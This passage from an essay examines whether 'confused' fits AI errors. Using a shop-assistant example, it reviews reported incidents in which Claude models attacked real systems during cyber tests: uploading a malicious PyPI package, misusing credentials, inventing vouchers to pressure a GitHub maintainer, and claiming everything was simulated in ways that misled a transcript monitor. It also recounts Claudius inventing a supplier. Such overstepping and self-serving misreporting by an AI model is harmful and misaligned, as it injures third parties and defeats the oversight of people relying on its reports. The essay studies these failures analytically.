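More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to the model's behaviour, as we would expect if the model already accepted this. Evidence that the model lacked permission made it behave much better. This fits the engineer's definition of a mismatch, because the model had estimated that the company was in scope when it was actually out of bounds, and correcting that estimate improved its behaviour. The result isn't conclusive, because a banner forbidding access is also an order. The model might have obeyed it without changing its mind about what the organisers had allowed before.

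Opus 4.7 may also have made a mistake about identity. On Unnsteinsson's account, it showed combinatory confusion if it took the company in its instructions and the company on the web to be the same company. The case is odd because one of the two was fictional, but people make this kind of mistake too, for example if they send a complaint to a real law firm because a firm in a television drama has the same name. The model's answers suggest something less simple, since the explanation it favoured was that a real company had lent its website to the organisers, which is a false belief about an arrangement.

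Whatever Opus 4.7 believed, it questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays. When the investigators asked who had granted permission, and whether this covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had none. The question was leading, since the investigators also asked what the model should do if it couldn't name a specific grant, and chatbots often give way under pressure. But the question gave the model no new facts, so it already had the information it needed to doubt its assumption, unlike the shop's assistant with the mis-scanned label. By its own estimate, there was a one in four chance that it was attacking a company that had nothing to do with the exercise.

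The early version of Opus 4.6 made a similar assumption. It accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command for giving up didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times. The model never described the environment as a simulation in its reasoning, but it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages, and raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else in only 1%. Anthropic has studied this run in less depth than the other three but finds it less worrying, largely because the model tried to stop.

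### The research model: a wrong answer to the right question

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While searching for the machine, it reached the public internet. It then ran tests and wrote about 50,000 tokens of reasoning to find out whether this internet was real.

Some security certificates were genuine, but some replies came back faster than the model thought possible over a real connection, so it decided that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. When it found other machines near its old target, it assumed they were other contestants' targets and broke into one.

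In its reasoning during this period, the model labelled 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous. The investigators then showed the same items one at a time to a fresh copy of the model that had not read the transcript, and it labelled 66% of them as signs of a real system. When they replayed the whole deliberation, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time, so the original conclusion wasn't just due to chance.

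This model is nevertheless the best candidate for an honest mismatch. It asked whether its environment was real, gathered evidence and acted on its answer. For most of the run, it gave the same answer to the investigators' questions. Readings of its activations mostly showed no hidden belief that the systems were real, except at one point where it seemed to be constructing reasons to continue after establishing that its internet access was real.

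Near the end, the model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic treated this as an encouraging sign, but the replays made it look more like luck. When the investigators restarted the model from that moment and let it take up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of replays. They also tried writing the start of its next passage of reasoning for it. The model backed off every time when they wrote that the situation was real, 14% of the time when they wrote a neutral opening, and never when they wrote that it was in a simulation.

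The rate of 5.5% doesn't tell us how long the attack would otherwise have lasted. If every stretch of ten actions gave the model a fresh and independent 5.5% chance of stopping, then

P(stops within n stretches) = 1 − (1 − 0.055)ⁿ

and it would have about a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions. But if the model tends to repeat its earlier decision, it could continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

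The experiment with prepared openings is good evidence that the model's view of its situation affected what it did. The model could have had a belief even if, as a critic might say, it only continued a text in which the author had just realised something important. A person who has just realised that a company is real also goes on to think and act accordingly.

The research model also had something to gain from its mistake, because it could keep looking for the flag if the internet was a replica. In another replay, the investigators told it that it could end the exercise without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. It gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was down. When they instead showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it left the real systems alone but always began to search for other targets that might be simulated. It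 seems to have been looking for a permitted way to finish, which a sealed replica of the internet would have given it.

### Mythos 5: one registry taken for two

Claude Mythos 5 went further than the others to complete its task. It decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which most people install Python software, and spent most of the run trying to get an account there. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new packages. The model then used one company's credentials to get into that company's database.

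Early in the run, Mythos 5 noticed that a protection on PyPI's registration page looked like one on the real internet. It reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay. It then decided, fairly confidently, that the internet was simulated. According to the July account, its stated reasons were that it didn't recognise the authorities behind the security certificates and that the systems showed a date in 2026, which it took to be staged.

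If we take this reasoning at face value, Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake from Opus 4.7. It thought that it shouldn't attack the real PyPI but could attack the registry in front of it, when they were the same registry. On Unnsteinsson's account, this is separatory confusion. His account fits this case better than Camp's, which is about merging two things. It also explains why the model's general principles didn't help, since the model applied them to a registry that it thought was somewhere else.

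The investigators had several reasons not to take the model's reasoning at face value. They showed the outputs of its tools, one at a time, to separate instances of Mythos 5, which labelled 79% of them as likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only three of the outputs, about 1%, that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation. For example, when security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. For the remaining 27%, it didn't address the question.

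They also stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to upload the package, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. That share had fallen to around 15% by about the 250th of almost 1,900 actions, and it was close to zero when the model published the package.

The model's answers also depended on how the investigators asked. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when they described its answer as a private note that no operator would read. When it acknowledged possible harm and they asked why it was continuing, it took the admission back in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When they asked why it was proceeding, it called this "a lazy hedge"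 and lowered the figure to 1 or 2%.

In the replays, evidence that the target was real changed the model's stated reasoning much more than its actions. When the investigators added this evidence at the point where the model was about to commit to the plan, statements that the target might be real appeared in the chain of thought in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But the share of replays in which the model acted outside the test environment stayed near 45%, and it also stayed there when they added evidence of a simulation. At an earlier point, this share stayed between about 74% and 89% whatever they added.

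One edit did stop the model from continuing with its original plan in every replay. In this edit, a line in the output plainly identified the other machine as a live host on the public internet, not a replica. In 22% of these replays, the model instead searched for a simulated place to upload the package.

The activations gave weaker evidence. The investigators looked at 234 actions where the model's text described the environment as simulated, and in 44 of them (19%), the software that puts activations into words described something as real. Another tool found activations associated with words like "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar text. Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own. It doesn't report how often the software would describe something as real when a model correctly believed it was in a simulation,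 so we can't tell how surprising 44 cases are. Nobody tested whether artificially strengthening the "real" signal would make the model stop, either.

The model's professed belief misled at least one other system. Anthropic tested a language model that monitors finished transcripts for dangerous behaviour. This monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the chain of thought, but only about 1% when it could, because the repeated claim that everything was simulated led it to classify the actions as harmless.

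### A second attack by the same model

Mythos 5 also attacked real people in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute reviewed 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, mostly in one long sequence by a single agent in late July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had enabled internet access deliberately, as was then its standard practice, so a faulty connection was not to blame this time.

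In the most serious run, the model wrongly assumed that a software project on GitHub belonged to the system it was supposed to attack. It tried to add malicious code to the project. When the project's maintainer refused, the model invented other people to vouch for the code. The maintainer refused again, and the run ended when its time was up.

In the replays, a warning had much more effect before the attack began than during it. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), a news report on the findings, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays. This fell to 13% when the investigators edited its notes beforehand to warn that it could harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2% of replays, or 5% when they inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real.

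Independent work by the institute supports this. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the institute repeatedly told the model its targets were real people with no connection to the test. The model often acknowledged that it would cause harm and continued, so it is hard to say that it was mistaken about whether the targets were real. The initial error about who owned the project looks like an ordinary mistake, but it doesn't explain why the model carried on after someone had corrected it.

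The institute's findings are the main outside check so far, and they cover only this second attack. Anthropic has also engaged METR, an organisation that tests AI models, to investigate the four earlier incidents with access to transcripts and staff. METR's other recent work on the company doesn't settle the matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only the company's own risk report. METR's November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its research is separate from the investigation (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Most of the evidence about the earlier attacks therefore comes from Anthropic, which built the models, although it has published the transcript of the PyPI attack so others can examine it.

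### Could Mythos 5 have been honestly wrong?

The comparison between 79% and 1% is less damaging than it looks. The instances that saw the outputs one at a time had not read the rest of the transcript, including the prompt in which Anthropic stated that there was no internet access. That statement was evidence, though false, and a reasonable model should have given it some weight. We can see how much difference this makes from the usual rule for updating a probability:

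odds of "real" after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if real) / P(evidence if simulated)

Suppose that a web page is twice as likely to look a certain way on the real internet as in a simulation. A model that starts with even odds should then think it twice as likely as not that the page is real. A model that starts with odds of 1 to 99, because it trusts the prompt, should move only to 2 to 99. Both have understood the page correctly. (These numbers are invented.)

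Mythos 5 may also have had a general tendency to expect simulations. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated, and the company suggests that this may incline its models to conclude they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain, a conclusion that would usually be right.

But if this defence were right, the model would have become less sure of the simulation as evidence against it built up. With the invented odds, seven independent pages of this kind would be enough to make "real" more likely than not. The pages weren't independent, since someone who had built one convincing imitation could have built others, so the model could reasonably have updated more slowly, but it updated in the wrong direction. Its answers acknowledged possible real-world harm most often near the start and almost never by the time it published the package. Having to look for a way to pay for a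 phone number to register an account should also have made it wonder what kind of exercise would require this.

### Bias, momentum and indifference

Motivated reasoning is an obvious explanation, and in people it usually produces real beliefs. A man who wants to drive home may persuade himself that he is sober enough, and he then holds a false belief for a bad reason. So if Mythos 5 reasoned this way, it could still have been wrong about its environment. The September diagnosis of biased reasoning is compatible with the July claim that the model had a false belief, but not with the suggestion that the belief was reasonable.

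It is harder to show that the model had a motive. It may simply have continued in the direction its own earlier text had taken. To test this, the investigators inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model had read, it stopped 90% of the time. When one turn followed the reminder, it stopped 55% of the time, and when three turns did, 40%. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. A model that keeps reading its own statements that the internet is simulated might keep making them because of this effect, whether or not they help it finish the task.

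Two findings suggest that momentum wasn't the only cause of the biased reasoning. First, the research model gave up readily when it had a permitted way to do so, which implies that pressure to finish was affecting it. Second, Anthropic trained another version of Mythos 5 with more exercises that teach a model to respect limits, including impossible tasks where the only rewarded response is to accept failure. In simulated tests, its reasoning scored an average of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The lower score suggests that the bias probably had something to do with avoiding failure, but the extra training covered other limits too, so it could have reduced the bias in another way.

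A cleaner experiment would offer Mythos 5 a permitted way out of the task and then ask it to judge the same evidence. If it became more likely to call the evidence real, pressure to finish the task had been affecting its judgment. If nothing changed, a better explanation would be a tendency to continue what it was already doing, or an ordinary expectation that it was in a simulation.

The model may also not have cared much whether the internet was real. In five places it responded to evidence that it might be by noting that its next step would work either way. Unlike the research model, it never tested the question systematically. In one replay it wrote that it was looking at the real registry or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless". But in the original run it didn't say such things when it was considering a harmful step. It also abandoned the upload when a plain statement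 left no room for doubt, which a completely indifferent model would have had no reason to do.

### Was there a stable belief at all?

Some of the evidence fits none of these explanations well. The run was too long for the context window, so the software twice replaced earlier text with a summary. After the first summary, the share of Mythos 5's answers that acknowledged possible real-world harm fell to almost zero. After the second, it jumped to about 40% and then settled around 30%, though nothing in the outside world had changed to justify these shifts.

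According to Infobae, the model in the GitHub attack described the project's maintainers as part of the simulation but other people in the same conversation as real. It is hard to see how both could be true. Anthropic later built simulated versions of these tests, in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. In about three quarters of those harmful runs, it treated everything as simulated. In the rest, it made a similar split to the one in the GitHub attack, accepting that the computers were real but claiming that the people were bots or actors. It never did severe harm while stating that both the computers and the people were real.

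This pattern could mean that the model acts harmfully only if it believes nobody will get hurt. It could also mean that the model produces whichever claim makes the next step look acceptable. The simulated tests can't easily distinguish the two, partly because the model was right that they were simulations.

Mythos 5 was unstable within a single run, so Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each conversation may have its own agent can't account for this. A better defence is that people can be inconsistent too. Someone avoiding bad news about her health may admit to a friend that something is wrong, deny it to her doctor, and plan a long holiday. We don't conclude that she has no beliefs about her health, though we may be unable to say exactly what they are.

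If replacing some text with a summary can change the model's answers this much, its view of the situation must have depended heavily on the notes in its context window. A person can also be misled by her own diary, but she has other memories to check it against. Within one run, the model had little to check its notes against except what it had learned in training.

### A belief that doesn't change what anyone does

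Mythos 5 wrote far more often than before that its target might be real, but it acted outside the test just as often. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use requires a belief to affect what a model does. By that standard, we might say that the model never believed its target might be real and had only learned to write that it might be.

That conclusion would be premature, because what someone does depends on what they want as well as what they believe. A clerk who learns that it is raining and still goes out without an umbrella may not mind getting wet. Similarly, Mythos 5 may have recognized that its target might be real but given this too little weight. The 88% is the share of replays in which the model mentioned this possibility, not a measure of how likely the model thought it was. The model could have raised its estimate from 2% to 20%, mentioned the possibility in nearly every replay,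 and continued because it would stop only if it was almost certain that the target was real.

We can write such a rule as

stop only if P(target is real) > t

where t is the model's threshold. A careful agent would set t very low for an action that could harm strangers. The results of the PyPI replays fit a model with a high threshold, since hints didn't stop it and a plain statement did. On this reading, its estimate did guide its actions, but only near certainty. In the engineer's terms, there was a mismatch, because a fully accurate estimate would have stopped the upload. There was also a bad rule for choosing actions, since the model went ahead at levels of doubt where it should have stopped to check.

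A fixed threshold doesn't explain the GitHub attack, where an early warning stopped most of the replays but explicit evidence hardly mattered once the attack had begun. Either the threshold rose as the model became committed to its plan, or its estimate of what was real no longer had much effect on what it did. In the second case, confusion about whether the victims were real doesn't seem to explain the later part of the attack, even if the model wrote in its chain of thought that they weren't. Anthropic's investigators acknowledge that they sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

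## Whether the word "confused" helps or misleads

The shop's assistant has told Jaya Patel that her lamp has arrived when it hasn't, and someone has to record the fault in the log before philosophers agree about belief. "Assistant confused two customers" would give an engineer a place to start looking, though perhaps the wrong one. "Assistant sent a wrong delivery status" is less likely to mislead her but gives her fewer ideas about the cause. The word "confused" might help or do harm whether or not it is literally true of a language model.

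### Names that assume the answer

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticized fellow AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". Calling a program's main loop that assumed, without showing it, that the program understood something. McDermott thought such a name could mislead many people, most of all the researcher who chose it. He suggested renaming the loop "G0034" and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it did some part of understanding. Melanie Mitchell later listed the lure of these "wishful mnemonics" among the common fallacies about AI, according to levon003 (2023), in *wishful mnemonics*.

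"Confused" names a failure, but like "understand", it also credits the assistant with an ability, because only something that can usually keep track of customers can lose track of them. That seems fair for an assistant that tells its customers apart most of the time. It would be too generous for a program that picked an order record at random.

The manager could try McDermott's test on her own log. She would write "the assistant was in state G0034", list what she has observed, and ask whether a colleague who read the list would come up with the word "confused".

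### Hallucination, confabulation and bullshit

There is already a long argument about what to call it when a chatbot makes something up. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, treat the popular words as metaphors. A metaphor uses a familiar subject to explain a less familiar one, as when someone who is thinking slowly says "I'm a little rusty today" and so compares a mind to a machine. They describe three ways for a metaphor to fail:

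- The two subjects aren't similar enough, as in "snakes are just big worms".
- Nobody knows how to match the parts of one subject to the parts of the other, as in "mathematics is poetry".
- The supposedly familiar subject is itself unclear, as in "life is hell".

They think "hallucination" fails in all three ways. A person who hallucinates has an experience of perceiving something that isn't there, and there is no evidence that chatbots have perceptual experiences. A chatbot's errors arise in producing sentences, which is a different kind of process from perceiving. Researchers also don't agree on what counts as a hallucination, even in people.

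Some critics of the term "hallucination" prefer "confabulation", which means filling a gap in memory with a convincing story, without intending to deceive. Pantsar and Fabry object that confabulations are about the speaker's own past, and a chatbot has no such past to misremember. Hicks and colleagues prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk that is indifferent to the truth. Pantsar and Fabry reply that a chatbot, unlike a bullshitter, has no agenda.

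"Hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" each suggest a different cause for a model's error. *Hallucination, bullshit, confabulation*, a blog post by the philosopher hilariusbookbinder, describes asking the chatbot Grok to explain "13 monkeys in a blender", a phrase the philosopher had just invented. Grok treated it as a little-known idiom and cited a Reddit post that didn't turn up in a search. If this was like a hallucination, something went wrong with what the model took in, and an engineer should check its sources. If it was confabulation, the model was missing the phrase's meaning, so the engineer should supply the information or train the model to answer "I don't know". If it was bullshit, nothing in the system responds to whether the answer is true, so better sources may not help.

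Researchers could distinguish between the last two by giving the model a document stating that the phrase is new and has no established meaning, then asking again. If the model then answers correctly, it was probably filling a gap. If it still invents Reddit posts, "indifferent to the truth" describes it better.

hilariusbookbinder favours "confabulation" because chatbots' errors are orderly and fit with the rest of what they write. The post compares them to a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who had lost his memory and took Sacks for a deli customer, an old friend and a kosher butcher within moments. It defends the effort over naming on the ground that we fix things better when we understand how they go wrong.

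Pantsar and Fabry would rather call the chatbot's answer "factually incorrect" or "wrong", and they ask what we would lose. We would lose a guess about what caused the error. A bad guess can be worse than none, so this doesn't refute them, but their plain words can't replace a diagnosis. Their standard also seems too strict. A computer virus isn't alive, yet people who hear the name rightly expect it to copy itself from machine to machine, so they disconnect the infected ones.

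"Confused" does badly on their test unless the writer says which sense is meant, because people use it for being wrong, for mixing things up and for feeling lost. It does worst when it means a feeling, since the similarity between a puzzled clerk and a language model is what is in dispute. It does much better when it means treating two customers as one. A clerk keeps one folder for both customers, and a network might keep one store of facts for both, so we know what corresponds to what. "Mismatch" doesn't need the test, because engineers can define it without mentioning minds.

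### What the wording does to researchers and readers

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, give "confused" as one of their opening examples, as a word that researchers use when a model's answers are inconsistent. They wanted to know how common such language is. They took sentences about a system or model, hid the words that referred to it, and had a small language model estimate which pronoun would fit in the gap:

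score = log [P("he" or "she") / P("it")]

A score above zero means the sentence treats the system more like a person. Among computer science papers that mentioned language models, the share of abstracts with at least one such sentence rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. But many of the verbs that produce high scores are ordinary in writing about language models, so part of the rise could come from a change in what the systems do. The scores also don't measure what the researchers believed.

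Ibrahim and Cheng care more about the assumptions behind the words. For example, researchers who think of a model's flattery as a human vice may try to fix it by telling the model to be more independent, which could distract them from how training produced the flattery. Similarly, an engineer who hears that the shop's assistant was confused may add "read the records carefully" to the prompt, as she might advise a new clerk, when putting a customer number on every record would work better. Ibrahim and Cheng credit human comparisons with helping to produce useful techniques, including chain of thought, but they want researchers to try other approaches as well.

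Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are less tolerant, at least about the text that models write before they answer, which they object to calling "reasoning" or "thinking". The developers of DeepSeek's R1 model highlighted an "aha moment" in such text, but Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a person says "aha" when something has changed in her mind, whereas the model has only added a word to its context. They would presumably object to "wait, I'm confused" for the same reason.

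Their evidence includes an experiment in which they trained networks on mazes, each with its solution and a record of the steps a standard search program had taken to find it. They trained other networks on the same material but swapped the records between mazes, so the steps had nothing to do with the maze. These networks solved new mazes about as well, and sometimes better. Accuracy fell only when the training material mixed correct and swapped records. The intermediate text can therefore help a network find an answer without being a sound account of how to get there.

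The reasoning text can affect what a model does. In the replays of the 2026 attacks, investigators wrote the opening of one Claude model's reasoning for it, and that opening largely determined whether the model backed off. Kambhampati and colleagues claim only that readers can't rely on the text to judge whether an answer is right.

Kambhampati and colleagues also describe a study by Palod and colleagues in which people saw a model's answer alone, with its reasoning text, or with a summary of that text. Participants could not check the answer themselves. Those who saw the reasoning text or the summary trusted the answer more, whether or not it was correct, and accepted more wrong answers. Kambhampati and colleagues report the direction of this effect but not its size.

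That study shows that human-sounding text can lead people to trust a model more than they should, but it didn't vary the labels used to describe what people saw. The result makes it plausible that human-sounding labels also raise trust, though they might instead lower it. People who read that an assistant "got confused" might trust it less than people who read that it "returned an incorrect value". Neither Pantsar and Fabry nor Ibrahim and Cheng tested this on readers.

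Researchers could use Jaya's case to test whether the word helps or misleads. Three groups would read reports of the incident that were identical except for one sentence, which would be "the assistant was confused", "the assistant sent a wrong delivery status" or "the assistant used the record of another customer with the same name". The researchers would then ask how much people trusted the assistant, who should compensate Jaya, and which of ten new cases the assistant would get wrong. The question about compensation has no agreed right answer, but the researchers could run the ten cases and count how many each group predicted correctly, which would show whether a description had helped people understand the system.

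### What plain words can hide

The best argument for mental vocabulary is that it lets people predict a lot from a short description. If the manager says "it thinks Jaya and Jonah are the same person", her staff can work out that the assistant may send Jaya's lamp to Jonah's street, tell Jonah about Jaya's complaint, or offer either of them a refund for the other's order. Someone with a complete description of the network's calculations could work this out too, in principle, but not quickly. If the manager could only describe these errors as "wrong", she would have three unrelated entries in her log. Dennett's intentional stance is appealing largely because it allows such short, useful descriptions.

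Refusing such words can also lead people to underestimate a model. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) warn that people who try hard not to treat models as human may make this mistake. They distinguish performance, how well a system does on a test, from competence, what it can do under ideal conditions. A nervous student, for example, can know the material and still fail the exam. Researchers readily accept that a model can do well on a test without the ability being tested, but they less often consider that a model may have the ability and do badly.

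Researchers can test a model's grammar by asking which of two sentences is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and telling it to reply with 1 or 2. They can instead compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences, which Hu and Frank found often gives better results. Judging sentences on request is a separate task from writing them, and a model can fail at it while still following the rule in its own writing.

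Unequal test conditions can make language models seem more confused than people when they aren't. In one study, people did better than models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. But only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher, Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

Millière and Rathkopf call this first kind of bias auxiliary oversight. They call another kind mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it doesn't do the task the way people do. A network that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if people don't add that way, whereas one that has only memorised a long list of sums can't.

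Suppose the shop's manager asks the assistant whether the two J. Patels are the same customer, and it wrongly answers yes. She might decide that it can't tell customers apart at all, when the way she asked caused the error. An engineer who is sure that the network only shuffles words has no reason to check whether it stores facts about each customer, so she won't find the cases where those facts are wrong.

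However, the same distinction is a reason to hesitate before calling a model "confused". Millière and Rathkopf describe networks that had learned a general method for a kind of arithmetic but kept giving wrong answers for a while because answers they had memorised earlier interfered. The Claude model that calculated 24 and kept writing 48 seems to have had a similar problem. It would be wrong to say that such a system is mixed up about the sum, or that it can't do it.

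Following the philosopher Ali Boyle, Millière and Rathkopf suggest using human abilities as a template for a search. Researchers start by looking for something like the human ability but stay ready to find something else. The manager can use "confused" this way in a fault log if she puts a question mark after it and someone replaces it once they know more. She should also write down which sense she means, because Millière and Buckner remark that authors who use psychological words differently tend to talk past one another.

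### Excuse and reproach

Calling someone confused can excuse him, because it implies that he meant to do the right thing. A clerk who sends a refund to the wrong customer because he is confused is in less trouble than one who does it as a favour to a friend. The word can also imply some blame. Unnsteinsson remarks that "confused" seems to fit only people who are partly responsible for their state, and this fits a clerk who saw two J. Patels and didn't bother to check the postcode.

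Calling software "confused" can excuse its behavior too early. Anthropic first attributed the 2026 attacks to an understandable false belief. If it had kept to that diagnosis, it might have repaired the test environment without changing the models' habits of reasoning.

The word "confused" can also lead people to blame the wrong party. If the manager changed the returns policy and forgot to update the prompt, saying "the assistant was confused" leaves out her mistake. Pantsar and Fabry suspect that AI companies like the word "hallucination" because it similarly hides a weakness in their product. They point out that OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 report that the term might mislead readers about how the model works, but kept using it. This doesn't establish a motive, and many people who don't sell AI products use the word too.

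A chatbot's apology doesn't settle who is responsible either. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots apologise because they echo what people say, and that there are reasons to doubt they are the kind of agent that can apologise. A person's apology normally accepts responsibility and helps repair trust. When the assistant writes "Sorry for the confusion!" to Jaya, nobody at the shop has yet accepted responsibility. The fault log needs one entry for what went wrong in the system and another for who will fix it.

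### The shopkeeper in a blazer

A real shop is a harder case than the Patels. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and the safety firm Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The staff called the shopkeeper Claudius.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* reports that on 31 March Claudius referred to a deal with Sarah at Andon Labs, who didn't exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another supplier. It then claimed to have signed contracts in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next day it told customers it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. After the date came up, it explained the episode as an April Fool's prank and went back to normal. Anthropic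 said it didn't know why this happened or how the model recovered.

VentureBeat's *Can AI run a physical shop?* says Claudius had an "existential crisis" and then "gaslit itself back to functionality". Anthropic's December 2025 follow-up, *Project Vend*, calls the episode a "strange identity crisis". The word "crisis" suggests distress, but nothing in the reported events shows any.

*"It was confused"* is milder and roughly describes what happened, but it is less clear what behavior it predicts. Someone who is confused about a supplier will usually be grateful for a correction, and Claudius responded to one by threatening to take its business elsewhere. The episode is also not a clear case of mistaking one thing for another. Claudius claimed to be a person but doesn't seem to have taken itself for anyone in particular, and Sarah was invented, so it wasn't mixing up two real people. A mismatch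 is more likely, since an estimate of itself as someone with a body would explain the offer to deliver. But the claims came and went within two days, and Claudius could also have been producing text that fitted the conversation without any lasting estimate of itself.

*"It produced false statements about itself"* is certainly true, and anyone with the messages can check it. It gives the shop reason to expect more such statements and perhaps to screen for them. But it leaves out the best clue to their cause, which is how well the statements fit together. Signing contracts, delivering orders and wearing a tie are all things a human shop owner might do.

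A description that names a suspected mechanism might read, *"The prompt gave the model the role of an owner, and after it had written about a meeting in person, it continued as a human owner would."* Claude's instructions did begin by telling it that it owned the business, and most of the shop owners in its training text must have been people. An engineer could test this explanation by resampling from just before the trouble began, editing the prompt in some runs to describe an AI system that manages a store and deleting the messages about Sarah in others. If either edit made claims to be human rarer, she would know what to change. If neither edit made a difference, the explanation would be wrong.

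The mechanism is only a guess until someone runs that test. Technical wording makes this easy to forget, and McDermott's warning applies to phrases like "role drift" as much as to "UNDERSTAND". Claude Sonnet 3.7 is several generations old, so the episode is weak evidence about what current models do.

The manager would do best to record the plain description of Jaya's wrong message first and add a diagnosis when she has evidence for one. The table lists the evidence she would need for each diagnosis, what she could then expect, and what she should try.

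| Diagnosis | Evidence needed | What it predicts | Repair to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural error | The message disagrees with the facts about the order | Similar errors in similar conditions, with no indication of where else to look | Correct the message, check replies before they go out, and look for the cause |
| Mismatch | The system holds a false estimate of the order's status, and correcting it changes the reply | Errors in everything that depends on that estimate, and not elsewhere | Correct the record or prompt, or fetch the status again before each reply |
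| Mistaking | Facts about Jonah keep turning up in answers about Jaya, wherever the two appear in the list | News about either customer changes answers about both, and errors appear where the two differ | Put a customer number on every record, and separate the facts that the system has merged |
| Biased reasoning | The assistant judges the same evidence differently when one conclusion would let it finish its task | Hints that it is wrong change little, while a permitted way to stop changes a lot | Reward it in training for admitting failure, and have a separate system judge the evidence |
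| Felt confusion | A state that appears when records conflict, drives both the search for an answer and the reports of puzzlement, and is felt, which no agreed test can show | Hesitation, questions and reports of puzzlement when records conflict, even if no answer is wrong | Resolve the conflict, or let the assistant ask for help or stop |
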